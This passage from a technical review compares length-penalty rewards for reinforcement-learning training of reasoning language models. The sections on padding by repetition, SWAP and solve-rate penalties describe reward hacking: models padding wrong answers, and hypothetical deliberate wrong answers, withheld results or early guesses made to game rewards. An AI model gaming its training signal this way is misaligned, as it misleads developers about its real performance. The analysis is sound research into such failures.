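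Arora and Zanette compared the penalty with two ways of shortening answers without reinforcement learning on length. First, they fine-tuned each model on its own shortest correct answers. Like the penalty, this favors short answers only if they are correct, but the 7B model's accuracy on the AIME fell from 55.7% to 20.0%. Second, they cut off the original model's answers at a fixed number of tokens. With a cutoff of 8,000, the 7B model got 88.6% on MATH500 using 3,321 tokens. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ was more accurate and used fewer tokens.

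The comparison stops at $\alpha = 0.4$. Nohara and colleagues used the same reward with values up to 1.0. At 1.0, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average earns only 0.27. They found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, which suggests that a stronger penalty would make the losses in the table worse.

### Correct-only rewards with the division left in

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* also uses a correct-only reward, but trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division by the standard deviation. The shortest correct answer to a question gets the largest bonus and the longest gets the smallest, with a floor so that every correct answer gets some bonus.

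The paper's objection to rewarding brevity in every answer, that short wrong answers and long correct ones get similar rewards, applies only if the length bonus is large. If correctness is worth 1 and the length bonus runs from 1 for the shortest answer to 0.1 for the longest, the longest correct answer earns 1.1. If wrong answers could also earn the bonus, the shortest wrong answer would get 1.0, so the model would have almost no reason to prefer the correct one. Under the correct-only rule, the wrong answer gets 0. With a length bonus ten times smaller, the longest correct answer would earn 1.01 and the shortest wrong one 0.1, even if wrong answers earned it too, so the problem would disappear.

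*Your Models Have Thought Enough* also cuts some rollouts short at several points, inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now, and trains on the resulting rollouts together with the full ones. The table compares the method's results with those of DAPO without a length reward, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | DAPO, no length reward | Cut rollouts and correct-only reward |
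|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 58.9%, 4,765 tokens | 61.1%, 3,822 | 63.3%, 2,710 |
| 7B | 74.5%, 4,026 tokens | 76.0%, 3,405 | 75.2%, 2,999 |

Neither model collapsed, although both were trained with the division that both Arora and Zanette, and Lee and colleagues, blame for rapid shortening. The cut rollouts may have helped by giving the model short correct answers that it rarely writes on its own. The 7B model again lost the most accuracy on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, where it scored 86.1% compared with 90.1% for DAPO. Its AIME accuracy was slightly higher than DAPO's. The 1.5B model gained accuracy on both benchmarks.

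The same paper includes a pilot experiment relevant to wrong answers. The researchers cut the 7B model's reasoning on MATH500 short and made the model answer from the opening part. The model still got over 90% of its originally correct answers right with the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about three-quarters with the first half, and nearly half with the first quarter.

When the researchers stopped the model early, some wrong answers became right, and this happened more often the earlier they stopped it. They conclude that extra reasoning can lead the model to a wrong answer. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because drawing a second answer to the same question also fixes some errors by chance. If the effect holds, it is an argument against rewarding long wrong answers.

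### Rewarding longer wrong answers

Yeo and colleagues did reward long failures, because they faced the opposite problem. They first trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to imitate the long reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview on 7,500 problems. They then trained both with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method that uses a second network to estimate the baseline.

When the reward depended only on correctness, both models' answers grew longer than the context window, and training accuracy fell nearly to zero at some points. Yeo and colleagues also call this a collapse, although here the answers became too long. Length fluctuated more in the Llama model, the weaker of the two.

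The cosine reward made the Llama model's length and accuracy more stable and improved its results on other benchmarks. With an added penalty on repetition, described below, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.1% to 59.4%. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.9% on MATH-500 and from 24.4% to 26.9% on AIME. Yeo and colleagues give no result for the Qwen model with the plain reward because that run collapsed.

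Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward changes the scores of correct answers, wrong answers and answers that reach the limit at once. They did not train a model with the falling reward for correct answers and a flat score for wrong ones. The plain reward failed because answers ran past the limit, so much of the stability might come from the −10 for reaching it or from the pressure on long correct answers.

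The paper also tested different end values for the rewards. When the reward for a correct answer rose with length, from 0 to 10, reasoning length grew explosively. When the scores for wrong answers stayed at −10 to 0 and only the reward for correct answers varied, a lower reward produced longer reasoning. The paper calls this effect trained risk aversion, because the model must be more confident before it gains by answering.

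For example, suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right if it reasons almost to the limit. If the reward for correct answers falls from 2 to 1 with length, reasoning that long has an expected reward of about 0.5. Answering almost immediately earns 2 if right and −10 if wrong, so its expected reward is higher only if the chance of being right is above 87.5%. This threshold is 78% if the reward for correct answers falls from 6 to 5, and 72.5% if it falls from 10 to 9.

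Under the cosine reward, running on almost to the limit is therefore a substitute for declining to answer, which GRPO-LEAD's flat −1 doesn't offer.

### Padding by repetition

With enough training, the model began to collect the reward for length on hard questions by repeating itself instead of trying to solve the problem. The word "alternatively", which usually starts a new approach, became less frequent. Yeo and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Under their settings, lengthening a wrong answer from half the limit to just short of it raises its score from −5 to almost 0.

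They added a penalty of 0.05 for each token in a 40-token stretch that has already appeared in the answer. A model that filled the second half of its window with repeated text would lose about 350 points to gain 5, ignoring discounts. In their comparison, the penalty produced shorter reasoning and better results on other benchmarks. It catches only exact repetition, so a model that rephrased the same step each time would avoid it.

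The repetition penalty worked best when it fell on the repeated tokens themselves. Yeo and colleagues did this with a discount, which reduces a reward's effect on tokens far from where it is given. Applying a discount factor of 0.999 per token to the penalty raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 58.0%.

When the reward for correctness was discounted by a factor of 0.99 per token, accuracy fell to 47.9%, from 50.4% before reinforcement learning. With this discount, a token 500 places before the end of the answer gets less than 1% of the credit, so early steps that lead to a solution earn almost nothing. The model began to abandon any approach that didn't soon produce an answer. This agrees with Ayoub and colleagues' finding that the discount factor must be close to 1 to protect accuracy.

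Yeo and colleagues found that when training accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed harder towards length, the model repeated itself more, and the repetition penalty had to be stronger. The reward encourages longer wrong answers, and at low accuracy most rollouts are wrong.

With the same number of training samples, the model did better with a window of 8,000 tokens than with one of 4,000 or 16,000. The paper's explanation is that models need more training to use a longer window. But the cosine curve stretches to fit the window, so a wrong answer of 6,000 tokens scores close to 0 in the 8,000-token window and far below 0 in the 16,000-token one. The larger window therefore also required wrong answers to be much longer to avoid a large penalty.

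*Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reuses the cosine reward and reports that the model's answers gradually got longer during training. It interprets the growth as more thorough exploration, but length alone can't show this, because the padded answers that Yeo and colleagues observed also got longer. According to Zhu and Li, AutoThink, like the cosine reward, lowers the reward for long correct answers and raises it for long wrong ones. They also describe a more cautious design, Light-R1, which limits the bonus for short correct answers to stop length from collapsing early in training.

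### Why the studies disagree

All four groups penalise long correct answers, but they treat wrong answers differently. Lee and colleagues want no length signal on wrong answers, and the other two correct-only designs apply none. Yeo and colleagues reward long wrong answers. The four groups had very different starting points.

| Study | Starting accuracy on MATH-500 | Algorithm | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Main problem observed |
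|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 1.7B | 88.8% | GRPO | yes | answers too short |
| Arora and Zanette, 1.5B and 7B | 84.7% and 93.3% | leave-one-out | no | lost accuracy on easy questions |
| *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, 1.5B and 7B | 79.6% and 92.0% | DAPO | yes | the 7B model lost accuracy on easy questions |
| Yeo and colleagues, 8B and 7B | 54.1% and 84.0% | PPO | no, baseline from a second network | answers too long |

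A model that solves nine questions in ten gives few wrong answers, so its reward signal is mostly about length. Pressure towards brevity then builds up easily, and the main danger is that its answers become too short. The Llama model solved about half of the same test questions, so wrong answers were a much larger share of its training signal. A rule for wrong answers that barely affects the stronger model could dominate the training of the weaker one.

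Which answers to penalize also depends on whether more reasoning would correct a wrong answer. Yeo and colleagues reward long wrong answers because they think it would. The pilot in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* suggests that it would not, at least for a strong model on MATH500. Once the Llama model could no longer solve more questions by thinking longer, it padded its answers to earn the reward.

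The amount of training also differed, and the number of steps is a poor guide to it. Arora and Zanette trained each model on about 25,600 responses, while the run in which the Llama model started repeating itself used about 960,000, over 37 times as many. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, every run was within three points of its starting accuracy after 200 steps, and the earliest collapse appeared at step 600. A short run can therefore make a reward look safer than it is. After 100 steps, the 1.5B model that Arora and Zanette trained with $\alpha = 0.4$ was already scoring 12 points lower on MATH500 than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they didn't train it for longer.

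## Experiments on delaying the penalty or scaling it to difficulty

A penalty applied only to correct answers can still damage a model. One of the two correct-only runs by Lee and colleagues collapsed, and in several other studies accuracy fell most on the easiest questions. Some researchers have therefore added a second condition that limits the penalty to a later stage of training, to questions the model handles well, or to particular parts of an answer. Each condition depends on the model's own behaviour, such as how often it solves a question, so in principle a model could avoid the penalty by changing that behaviour instead of writing less.

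### Waiting for accuracy to settle

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, first posted in 2025, propose a "lazy" length penalty. It applies to a rollout only if three things are true:

1. The answer is correct.
2. Training accuracy has reached a phase of stable improvement.
3. The response is longer than the minimal correct length by more than a set tolerance.

Delaying the penalty is meant to preserve exploration. Early in training, a model is still finding out which approaches work, and a penalty can stop it from trying long ones. Training of Kimi k1.5 began without a length term.

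Yuan and colleagues also want to reduce the compute used in training, so they report response length averaged over the training steps. This average fell by 40% on logic puzzles, while performance rose by 14 points. It fell by 33% on mathematics problems with no loss of performance. These figures are for all three conditions together, so they don't show which one protects accuracy.

The tolerance fixes a weakness in Arora and Zanette's reward, which can differ as much between two answers of almost equal length as between two of very different lengths. With a tolerance of 100 tokens, for example, correct answers of 2,000 and 2,010 tokens would earn the same reward, so GRPO would have no difference to magnify. The minimal correct length is less reliable than the tolerance. If it comes from the model's own rollouts, one lucky guess of 300 tokens could expose every careful solution to the penalty,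 though the paper does not report this problem.

### A budget that moves with the model

Lee and colleagues designed ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward) to prevent the collapse they had seen with fixed bonuses. Wrong answers have no length term. At training step $t$, a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earns

$$r = 1 + \alpha_t\,\frac{\log\left(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\right)}{\log 6}$$

Two quantities in this formula change during training:

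1. The budget $B_t$ is 85% of a running average of the length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens.
2. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. After a warm-up of 200 steps, it grows by 2% per update, up to 0.5. If average training accuracy has fallen by 2 points or more over 100 steps, it shrinks by 5% instead, down to a minimum of 0.01.

The formula as printed fails for many correct answers because the logarithm is undefined once an answer reaches 1.2 times the budget, only 2% above the average length. An implementation must therefore cap the value, and the cap sets the reward for a large share of the longer correct answers.

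The table compares ACOER with a reward for correctness alone and with the correct-only run that survived, which used a fixed bonus of up to 0.3. Each entry gives accuracy and average tokens. MATH-Hard contains 1,324 difficult competition problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 | 76.4%, 7,958 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 55.3%, 9,579 |
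| Correctness only | 88.8%, 4,091 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 56.2%, 7,982 |
| Fixed correct-only bonus | 84.4%, 2,255 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 33.2%, 4,767 |
| ACOER | 88.4%, 2,134 | 78.1%, 3,509 | 36.7%, 8,922 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

ACOER used about as few tokens as the fixed bonus and kept its accuracy on all four tests. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell only on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, from 78.4% to 74.6%.

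However, the evidence that ACOER prevents collapse comes from a single run, and one of the two runs with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse. Lee and colleagues report no run without the moving budget or without the accuracy check, so we can't tell which part helped, if either did.

The accuracy check may do little to prevent the collapse seen in correct-only runs. The paper attributes that collapse to magnification in all-correct groups, but the coefficient cancels in those groups, so lowering $\alpha_t$ changes nothing there. The check can also miss a slow decline. If training accuracy fell by 1.9 points every 100 steps, $\alpha_t$ would keep growing, and the model would lose 19 points over 1,000 steps. The late decline in the surviving run with the fixed bonus was also too slow to trigger a check of this kind.

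Their argument for the moving budget has a similar problem. They say that with a fixed limit, small savings earn larger bonuses as answers get shorter, but with their linear bonus, each token saved is worth the same at any length. The moving budget itself makes each token worth more, because 100 tokens is a larger fraction of a smaller budget. The logarithm probably does more to protect the model than the moving budget does. Shortening an answer from the full budget to 90% of it raises the bonus by $0.23\alpha_t$, while going from 20% to 10% of the budget adds only $0.05\alpha_t$.

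A model could raise its own budget by writing longer correct answers. But the budget averages over many answers, so one long answer would gain almost nothing and would lose part of its own bonus. Lee and colleagues report no sign that models did this.

### Penalizing only questions the model already solves

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, saw collapse much earlier in training. They trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with Arora and Zanette's correct-only reward ($\alpha = 0.2$), and accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. Their alternative, GRPO-λ, ranks the 128 groups in each batch by their share of correct answers. It applies the length penalty to the top 20% of groups and gives the rest an ordinary reward of 1 or 0.

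The table gives accuracy and average tokens on the easiest and hardest of the paper's mathematics tests, and the average accuracy over five tests.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4%, 2,370 | 74.1%, 15,326 | 81.9% |
| Correctness only | 95.8%, 2,355 | 72.7%, 15,154 | 82.3% |
| Penalty on every group, stopped before collapse | 95.4%, 1,323 | 71.9%, 9,266 | 81.9% |
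| Penalty on every group, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 94.6%, 250 | 32.1%, 2,037 | 68.5% |
| GRPO-λ | 95.5%, 1,114 | 74.4%, 8,714 | 83.4% |

The collapsed model still solved almost all the grade-school problems, using a tenth of the tokens, but lost more than half of its accuracy on the AIME. Arora and Zanette had instead seen the largest losses on grade-school problems. The training questions may explain part of the difference. Dai and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Even at a 75% success rate, the top of that range, about 1% of groups of 16 are all correct, so magnification in uniform groups probably didn't start this collapse. Most of the pressure to shorten answers came from groups with some wrong answers, where the reward for correctness should have been strong enough to protect accuracy.

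GRPO-λ removed the penalty from most of those groups, and training stayed stable for 100 steps. But penalizing only a fifth of the groups also makes the penalty much weaker overall. Dai and colleagues report no run that penalized a random fifth of the groups or used a smaller $\alpha$, so choosing the groups by accuracy may not have mattered. Stopping the ordinary penalty in time would have given nearly the same saving, with average accuracy 1.5 points lower.

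Because of the ranking, GRPO-λ also penalizes a fifth of the groups in every batch, even when the model does badly on every question. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, use a fixed threshold instead. When they sampled eight answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, only 46.9% of the problems produced both right and wrong answers. They wanted to teach brevity with the all-correct groups, which give no training signal under a plain correctness reward.

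In their method, a length term applies when at least 75% of the answers in a group are correct. Each correct answer then gains or loses reward in proportion to how far its length is from the average correct answer:

$$\text{length term}_i = \frac{\bar L_C - L_i}{500}, \quad \text{limited to between } -0.5 \text{ and } 1$$

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would favour long answers, but the text says that shorter answers score higher.)

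This term is large. An answer 500 tokens shorter than average earns 2 instead of 1, and one 250 tokens longer earns 0.5. Suppose six of eight answers are correct, three with 2,000 tokens and three with 3,000. The short correct answers earn 2 each, the long ones 0.5 and the wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.94, so the long correct answers have a negative advantage.

Mu and colleagues started from DeepScaleR-Preview. In one comparison, they trained models with and without the length term, capping responses at 4,096 tokens during training. Each entry gives accuracy and average tokens.

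| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3%, 3,043 | 40.3%, 9,588 | 62.8%, 6,057 |
| Cap only | 87.6%, 2,908 | 40.1%, 8,821 | 62.6%, 5,597 |
| Cap and length term | 83.6%, 1,837 | 39.9%, 8,525 | 60.8%, 4,839 |

The threshold protected hard questions, as intended, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points on MATH-500, the easiest of the tests. A condition on the group's accuracy concentrates the length penalty on easy questions. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the length term reduced the average answer to 4,492 tokens, and Mu and colleagues describe performance as closely maintained. Even with the threshold, they had to stop after 400 steps because further training hurt performance. They chose the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that lost no more than one point on 200 validation problems.

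### Scaling the penalty by the solve rate

A penalty can also change gradually with the solve rate (the pass rate of a question's group), as does ALP, the adaptive length penalty in the DRPO comparison. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues introduced ALP in *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) to use fewer tokens on easy questions and more on harder ones. DDCA's pass-rate factor has the same purpose. According to *Just Enough Thinking*, ALP halved the token usage of DeepScaleR-Preview without a significant loss of performance and gave higher accuracy on the hardest problems than a fixed budget or a uniform penalty.

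*To Think or Not to Think* found that training three Qwen3 models with ALP barely reduced their token use. The table gives average accuracy and token counts over four mathematics tests.

| Model | Correctness only | ALP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2%, 9,049 | 42.3%, 9,862 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8%, 7,767 | 54.9%, 7,389 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6%, 8,371 | 58.8%, 8,292 |

ALP used 9% more tokens than ordinary GRPO on the smallest model, and 5% and 1% fewer on the other two. The strength of the penalty may explain this. The DRPO comparison showed that ALP's results depend heavily on its coefficient, so a setting that works for one model may have no effect on another.

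GRPO-λ, the 75% threshold and ALP all reduce the length penalty when the model fails more often, so a model could avoid the penalty by deliberately getting some answers wrong. None of the three papers reports this, and it is unlikely because GRPO compares the answers within a group. Suppose that all 16 answers in a group are correct and each loses 0.1 for its length, under a penalty proportional to the solve rate. If one answer were wrong instead, the penalty would drop by a sixteenth, or about 0.006 per answer. Every answer in the group would get this reduction, so most of it would disappear when GRPO subtracts the group average. Only the wrong answer would lose the reward of 1 for being correct.

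The solve rate can also fall without any such incentive, because strong pressure on length makes the model worse. The penalty then eases, as its designers intend. This protection depends on an accurate estimate of the solve rate, and 16 rollouts give only a rough one. A model that solves a question 70% of the time will pass a 75% threshold in about 45% of its groups of 16.

### Letting each question decide whether shorter is better

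ALP rests on the assumption that harder questions need longer reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* tested this by sampling 64 answers to each question from untrained Qwen3 models. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for answers near or slightly below the average length of the correct ones. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. This is a correlation, and a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, but the result doesn't support using extra tokens on questions a model almost never solves.

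The researchers also trained models with the reward $y_i - L_i/L_{\max}$, which penalizes length in every answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers abruptly became very short after about 35 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers got shorter at first and then longer again. Its correct answers were still shrinking, but its wrong ones grew, and fewer of its responses contained a final answer that the program could read. The largest model stayed fairly stable.

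With the opposite reward, $y_i + L_i/L_{\max}$, responses grew almost to the limit. Only about 35% of the smallest model's responses and 40% of the largest model's still reached a readable answer, and these answers were no more accurate than before. Much of the added text was repetition, as in the experiments by Yeo and colleagues.

The paper's proposed method, CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation), uses the reward formula, compared earlier, that adds or subtracts $L_i/L_{\max}$ depending on the question. It sorts the group's 16 rollouts by length, then favours shorter rollouts if the shorter half has more correct answers and longer ones if the longer half does. If the halves tie, it uses only the correctness reward.

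When every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, the two halves always tie, so CARE applies no length pressure. This avoids the magnification that GRPO causes in such groups, but CARE also never directly shortens answers to questions the model always solves, where overthinking is most obvious.

The reward often favours long or short answers by chance. Suppose that a model solves a question half the time and that length has no effect on its accuracy. Two halves of eight rollouts each then have the same number of correct answers in only 20% of groups, so the reward favours one length over the other in the remaining 80%. These errors cancel out on average, but with a coefficient of 1 they add a lot of noise.

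The paper checks how stable the direction is by recomputing it from random subsets of the rollouts. When the full group favoured one direction, a random eight of the 16 rollouts agreed about three-quarters of the time. Agreement was much higher over all groups, including those that tied. Together, these rates imply that the full group favoured a direction in at most 27% of cases for the smallest model and about 20% for the other two, so most of the training used the plain correctness reward.

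In the paper's main results, CARE was more accurate than ordinary GRPO by 2.6, 2.6 and 1.0 points on the three models, averaged over four tests, and used 8% to 11% fewer tokens. When the researchers evaluated the models three more times with different random seeds, the average leads on the same tests were smaller, at 1.7, 0.7 and 0.6 points. All the figures appear to come from one training run per model, so they don't show how much the lead would vary if the training were repeated.

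Two ablations changed the size of the length term. Halving the coefficient lowered average accuracy and raised token use on all three models. Scaling the term by the difference in accuracy between the two halves also gave worse averages. No run assigned the directions at random, which would have tested whether comparing the two halves matters.

CARE is the only design in this group for which researchers have measured how training changes the quantity that controls the reward, which is the gap in accuracy between the shorter and longer halves of the answers. On AIME 2025 questions of medium difficulty, this gap was 56.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model after ordinary GRPO and 39.3 points after CARE. The gap was also smaller after CARE in most of the other comparisons. This could mean that the model had learned a suitable length for each question. But the lengths of its correct answers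 also varied less in most comparisons, and if all answers have similar lengths, the two halves will tend to be equally accurate whether or not that length is suitable.

A model could also try to earn the length bonus by padding wrong answers. On a question where the reward favours long answers, a wrong answer close to the limit earns almost 1, nearly as much as a short correct one. But if padding becomes common, the longer half of the answers fills with wrong ones and the reward switches to favouring short answers, a correction the cosine reward lacks.

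### Penalizing only part of an answer

The designs so far penalize a response as a whole, so the step that solves the problem is penalized as much as any later recheck. A narrower penalty could apply only to the text after the first correct answer, to discourage the model from repeatedly verifying a solution it has already reached.

LC-R1 (2025) combines a reward for removing text after the solution with a reward for overall brevity. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other methods on five mathematics tests. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, LC-R1 cut the average answer from 9,775 tokens to 4,953, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.1%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.9%. The comparison doesn't test LC-R1's two rewards separately, so either could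 have caused the loss.

The training program has the correct answer to compare with, but the model doesn't. Any penalty on text after the right answer will therefore probably also make the model check less after wrong answers, when a check could have helped. The model could also avoid the penalty without checking less by not writing its result down until the end. The comparison doesn't test this possibility.

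Li, Li and colleagues propose a different method, SWAP (Step-wise Adaptive Penalization), which divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and estimates how much each step helps:

1. After each step $k$, compute $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the known correct answer.
2. Reward the step for any rise above the highest earlier value: $\Delta_k = \max(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j)$.
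3. If the whole response is longer than the median correct one, $L_{\text{med}}$, compute a total penalty $P = (L - L_{\text{med}})/L_{\text{med}}$.
4. Divide $P$ among the steps, with larger shares for steps that raised the log-probability least.
5. If the final answer is correct, combine these step rewards with the ordinary group advantage, at a weight of 0.3. If it is wrong, ignore them.

For example, a correct response of 6,000 tokens in a group with a median of 4,000 receives a total penalty of 0.5, most of which falls on steps that made little progress. Such steps are common, since only 4% of steps in the original model's responses raised the measure by more than 0.5.

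The paper's ablation on the 1.5-billion model compares the parts of this design:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole answer, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step rewards, penalty divided evenly among steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Step rewards, larger share of the penalty on unhelpful steps | 53.4% | 3,486 |

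Most of the gain in accuracy came from rewarding progress rather than from how SWAP distributes the penalty. Distributing the penalty unevenly saved another 25% of tokens at the same accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 64.2% to 66.8% accuracy, while its answers shrank from 8,283 tokens to 4,072.

The results depend on the weight given to the step rewards and on the step size. Accuracy on the AIME fell sharply once the weight rose above about 0.4. With steps of 150 tokens instead of 350, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 83.6%. With steps of 650 tokens, answers on the 2024 AIME grew from 4,915 tokens to 7,658, and accuracy fell from 33.9% to 29.0%. A developer would probably need to tune the step size again for a different model or kind of question.

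SWAP is easier to game than the penalties based on the solve rate. Its step rewards depend on each rollout's own text, so subtracting a group average doesn't cancel the benefit of inflating them. The rule in step 2 does keep a model from earning more by lowering its confidence and raising it again, because the progress rewards always add up to the difference between the highest log-probability reached and the starting value.

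The rule doesn't stop a model from writing down a likely answer early. Writing "the answer is probably 12" can raise the probability of 12 without any reasoning behind it. If 12 is right, the step with the guess gets most of the progress reward, and the steps that work out the solution get most of the penalty.

Li, Li and colleagues don't test for this. They found that after training, a larger share of steps raised the log-probability of the correct answer, which they interpret as the removal of redundant text. Earlier guessing could also explain the increase. Checking how often the trained model states its answer before deriving it would tell the two explanations apart.

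## What developers of large models report

Most of the controlled experiments so far used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of much larger models must also choose which answers to penalize, and a mistake costs them far more. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, has described how it controlled response length in several generations of models, and it has changed its method repeatedly.

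### Why Kimi k1.5 started without a penalty

*Kimi k1.5* reports that accuracy and answer length rose together for about 150 iterations in the training of a smaller internal model, and length rose fastest on the harder tests. Across checkpoints, each extra 1,000 tokens went with about 1.4 more points of accuracy on MATH500 and 3.4 on the 2024 AIME. Checkpoints with longer answers had usually been trained for longer too, so these trends don't separate the benefit of length from the benefit of training.

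The developers also trained two models of different sizes on the same data, which gives some evidence on whether results from small models apply to large ones. The smaller model could match the larger one's accuracy but generally needed more tokens to do so. On a set of hard competition problems, 1,000 extra tokens were associated with a gain of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. If the extra length caused those gains, a penalty tuned on the smaller model would lower the larger model's accuracy by about twice as much for each token removed. On MATH500, the difference was small and reversed, with gains of 2.5 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger.

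Preliminary experiments suggested that a length penalty could slow training early on. The developers therefore trained without one at first, then added a constant penalty for the rest of the run. They call this a gradual warm-up but describe a single switch, and they don't say how they chose when to make it.

They don't explain the slowdown either, but another of their decisions suggests a cause. They left out the second network that some algorithms use to score partial answers, because it would give a wrong step a low score even if the model later corrected it. They wanted the model to learn trial and error from rollouts that go wrong and then recover. Those rollouts tend to be long, so an early length penalty would discourage trial and error while the model is still learning it.

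The sampling of questions may have added to the problem. The developers sampled questions in proportion to the model's failure rate, so a question it solved 10% of the time came up nine times as often as one it solved 90% of the time. Early in training, this produces many groups with no correct answer. The only signal in such a group comes from the Kimi length term, which penalizes long failures. Later in training, the same sampling probably protects accuracy, because it reduces the number of all-correct groups, in which only length distinguishes the answers.

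These explanations are untested. The ablations in *Kimi k1.5* cover model size, the order of the questions and the use of wrong answers in the update, but no run leaves out the length penalty or applies it from the start.

### Removing questions that the model can guess

The developers of Kimi k1.5 drop any question that a model guesses correctly within eight tries without reasoning. This removes the questions on which a length penalty most rewards guessing. They report that eight tries were enough to remove most of the easily guessed questions.

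If each guess is right with probability $p$, the filter removes the question with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. That is 90% for the earlier four-option question, where a guess is right 25% of the time and guessing is the better strategy even under a correct-only penalty. It is only 34% for the hard question, where a guess is right 5% of the time. For a question like that, guessing is the better strategy under an unconditioned penalty but not under a correct-only penalty of the same size.

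The filter tests only guesses made with no reasoning. A model that reasons briefly, rules out most of the possible answers and then picks one may be right much more often, and the filter would miss such questions. The filter also runs before reinforcement learning starts, so it keeps questions that become guessable as the model improves. It can also remove questions that the model gets right without reasoning because it knows the answer, and those are the questions on which shorter answers are safest.

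Any penalty that depends on correctness also relies on the verifier. For mathematics, the Kimi developers trained two models to judge answers, each on about 800,000 examples. In manual spot checks, the model that gave a verdict directly was right about 84% of the time and the one that reasoned first was right 98.5% of the time, so they used the second. A short wrong answer marked as correct would have received the bonus for brevity as well as the reward for being right.

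### A separate stage for short answers

The developers also made a version of Kimi k1.5 that writes short answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they chose the model with the best balance of performance and token use and trained it again with the length penalty and a much lower limit on response length. Unlike the penalty, the limit doesn't depend on correctness, and the developers accepted that it would penalize some possibly correct answers.

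The short-answer model scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, using 3,272 tokens on average, and 94.6% on MATH500. The main long-answer model scored 77.5% and 96.2%. The gap is much wider on the AIME, the harder test, as it was with Hou and colleagues' token caps on QwQ-32B. But the gap doesn't show how much accuracy was lost in the second stage, because the model that entered that stage may not have been the long-answer model with these scores. The checkpoint from that stage with the shortest answers scored 88.2% on MATH500, using about as many tokens as models that don't reason at length.

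Three alternatives were less token-efficient:

1. Averaging the weights of a long-answer model and a short-answer one, with no further training.
2. Sampling eight answers to each question and training the model to imitate the shortest correct one.
3. Training on pairs of answers, in which the preferred one is the shortest correct answer and the other is either wrong and longer or correct and at least 1.5 times as long.

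Imitation and preference training both favour short answers only if they are correct, while averaging the weights does not depend on correctness. The comparison of training methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning on correctness. The lower limit might account for much of the saving, but the developers didn't test the second stage with that limit alone.

### From a fixed cap to one that switches on and off

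Kimi K2's developers set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task when training the model, which has about a trillion parameters. They cut off and penalized any response that exceeded the maximum. They argued that longer answers often aren't worth the extra tokens outside reasoning tasks.

A penalty of this kind can bring back the incentive to stop early, as *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues for a controller, a separate agent that decides how another model's reasoning should proceed. The paper instead lowers the reward of a correct answer from 1 towards $1-\alpha$ as it overruns the budget. A wrong answer loses up to $\alpha$ for overrunning, and also for leaving budget unused. Like the cosine reward, this penalizes short wrong answers, but it doesn't reward them for running past the budget. A controller that can't solve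 a question still gets the highest reward by using the whole budget before it stops.

*Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot AI, 2026) describes another drawback of rigid budgets, which it calls length-overfitting. Models trained under them often couldn't use a larger token budget on hard problems later, and kept to the truncated style of reasoning they had learned.

The remedy, called Toggle, alternates between two phases every few iterations. In one phase, the reward is plain correctness and the model may write up to the maximum length. In the other, a token budget $B$ applies to each question:

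$$\tilde r_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } \bar r < \theta \ \text{ or } \ L_i \le B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the correctness reward, $\bar r$ is the group's accuracy and $\theta$ is a threshold. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, so the budget can only lower the reward for correct answers, and only on questions that the model already solves often enough.

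The table shows scores for the four answers from the earlier example, with a budget of 4,000 tokens and a threshold of 0.4, both chosen for illustration. Like Kimi k1.5, Kimi K2.5 subtracts the group average and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Reward with budget | Advantage with budget | Advantage without budget | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.625 |
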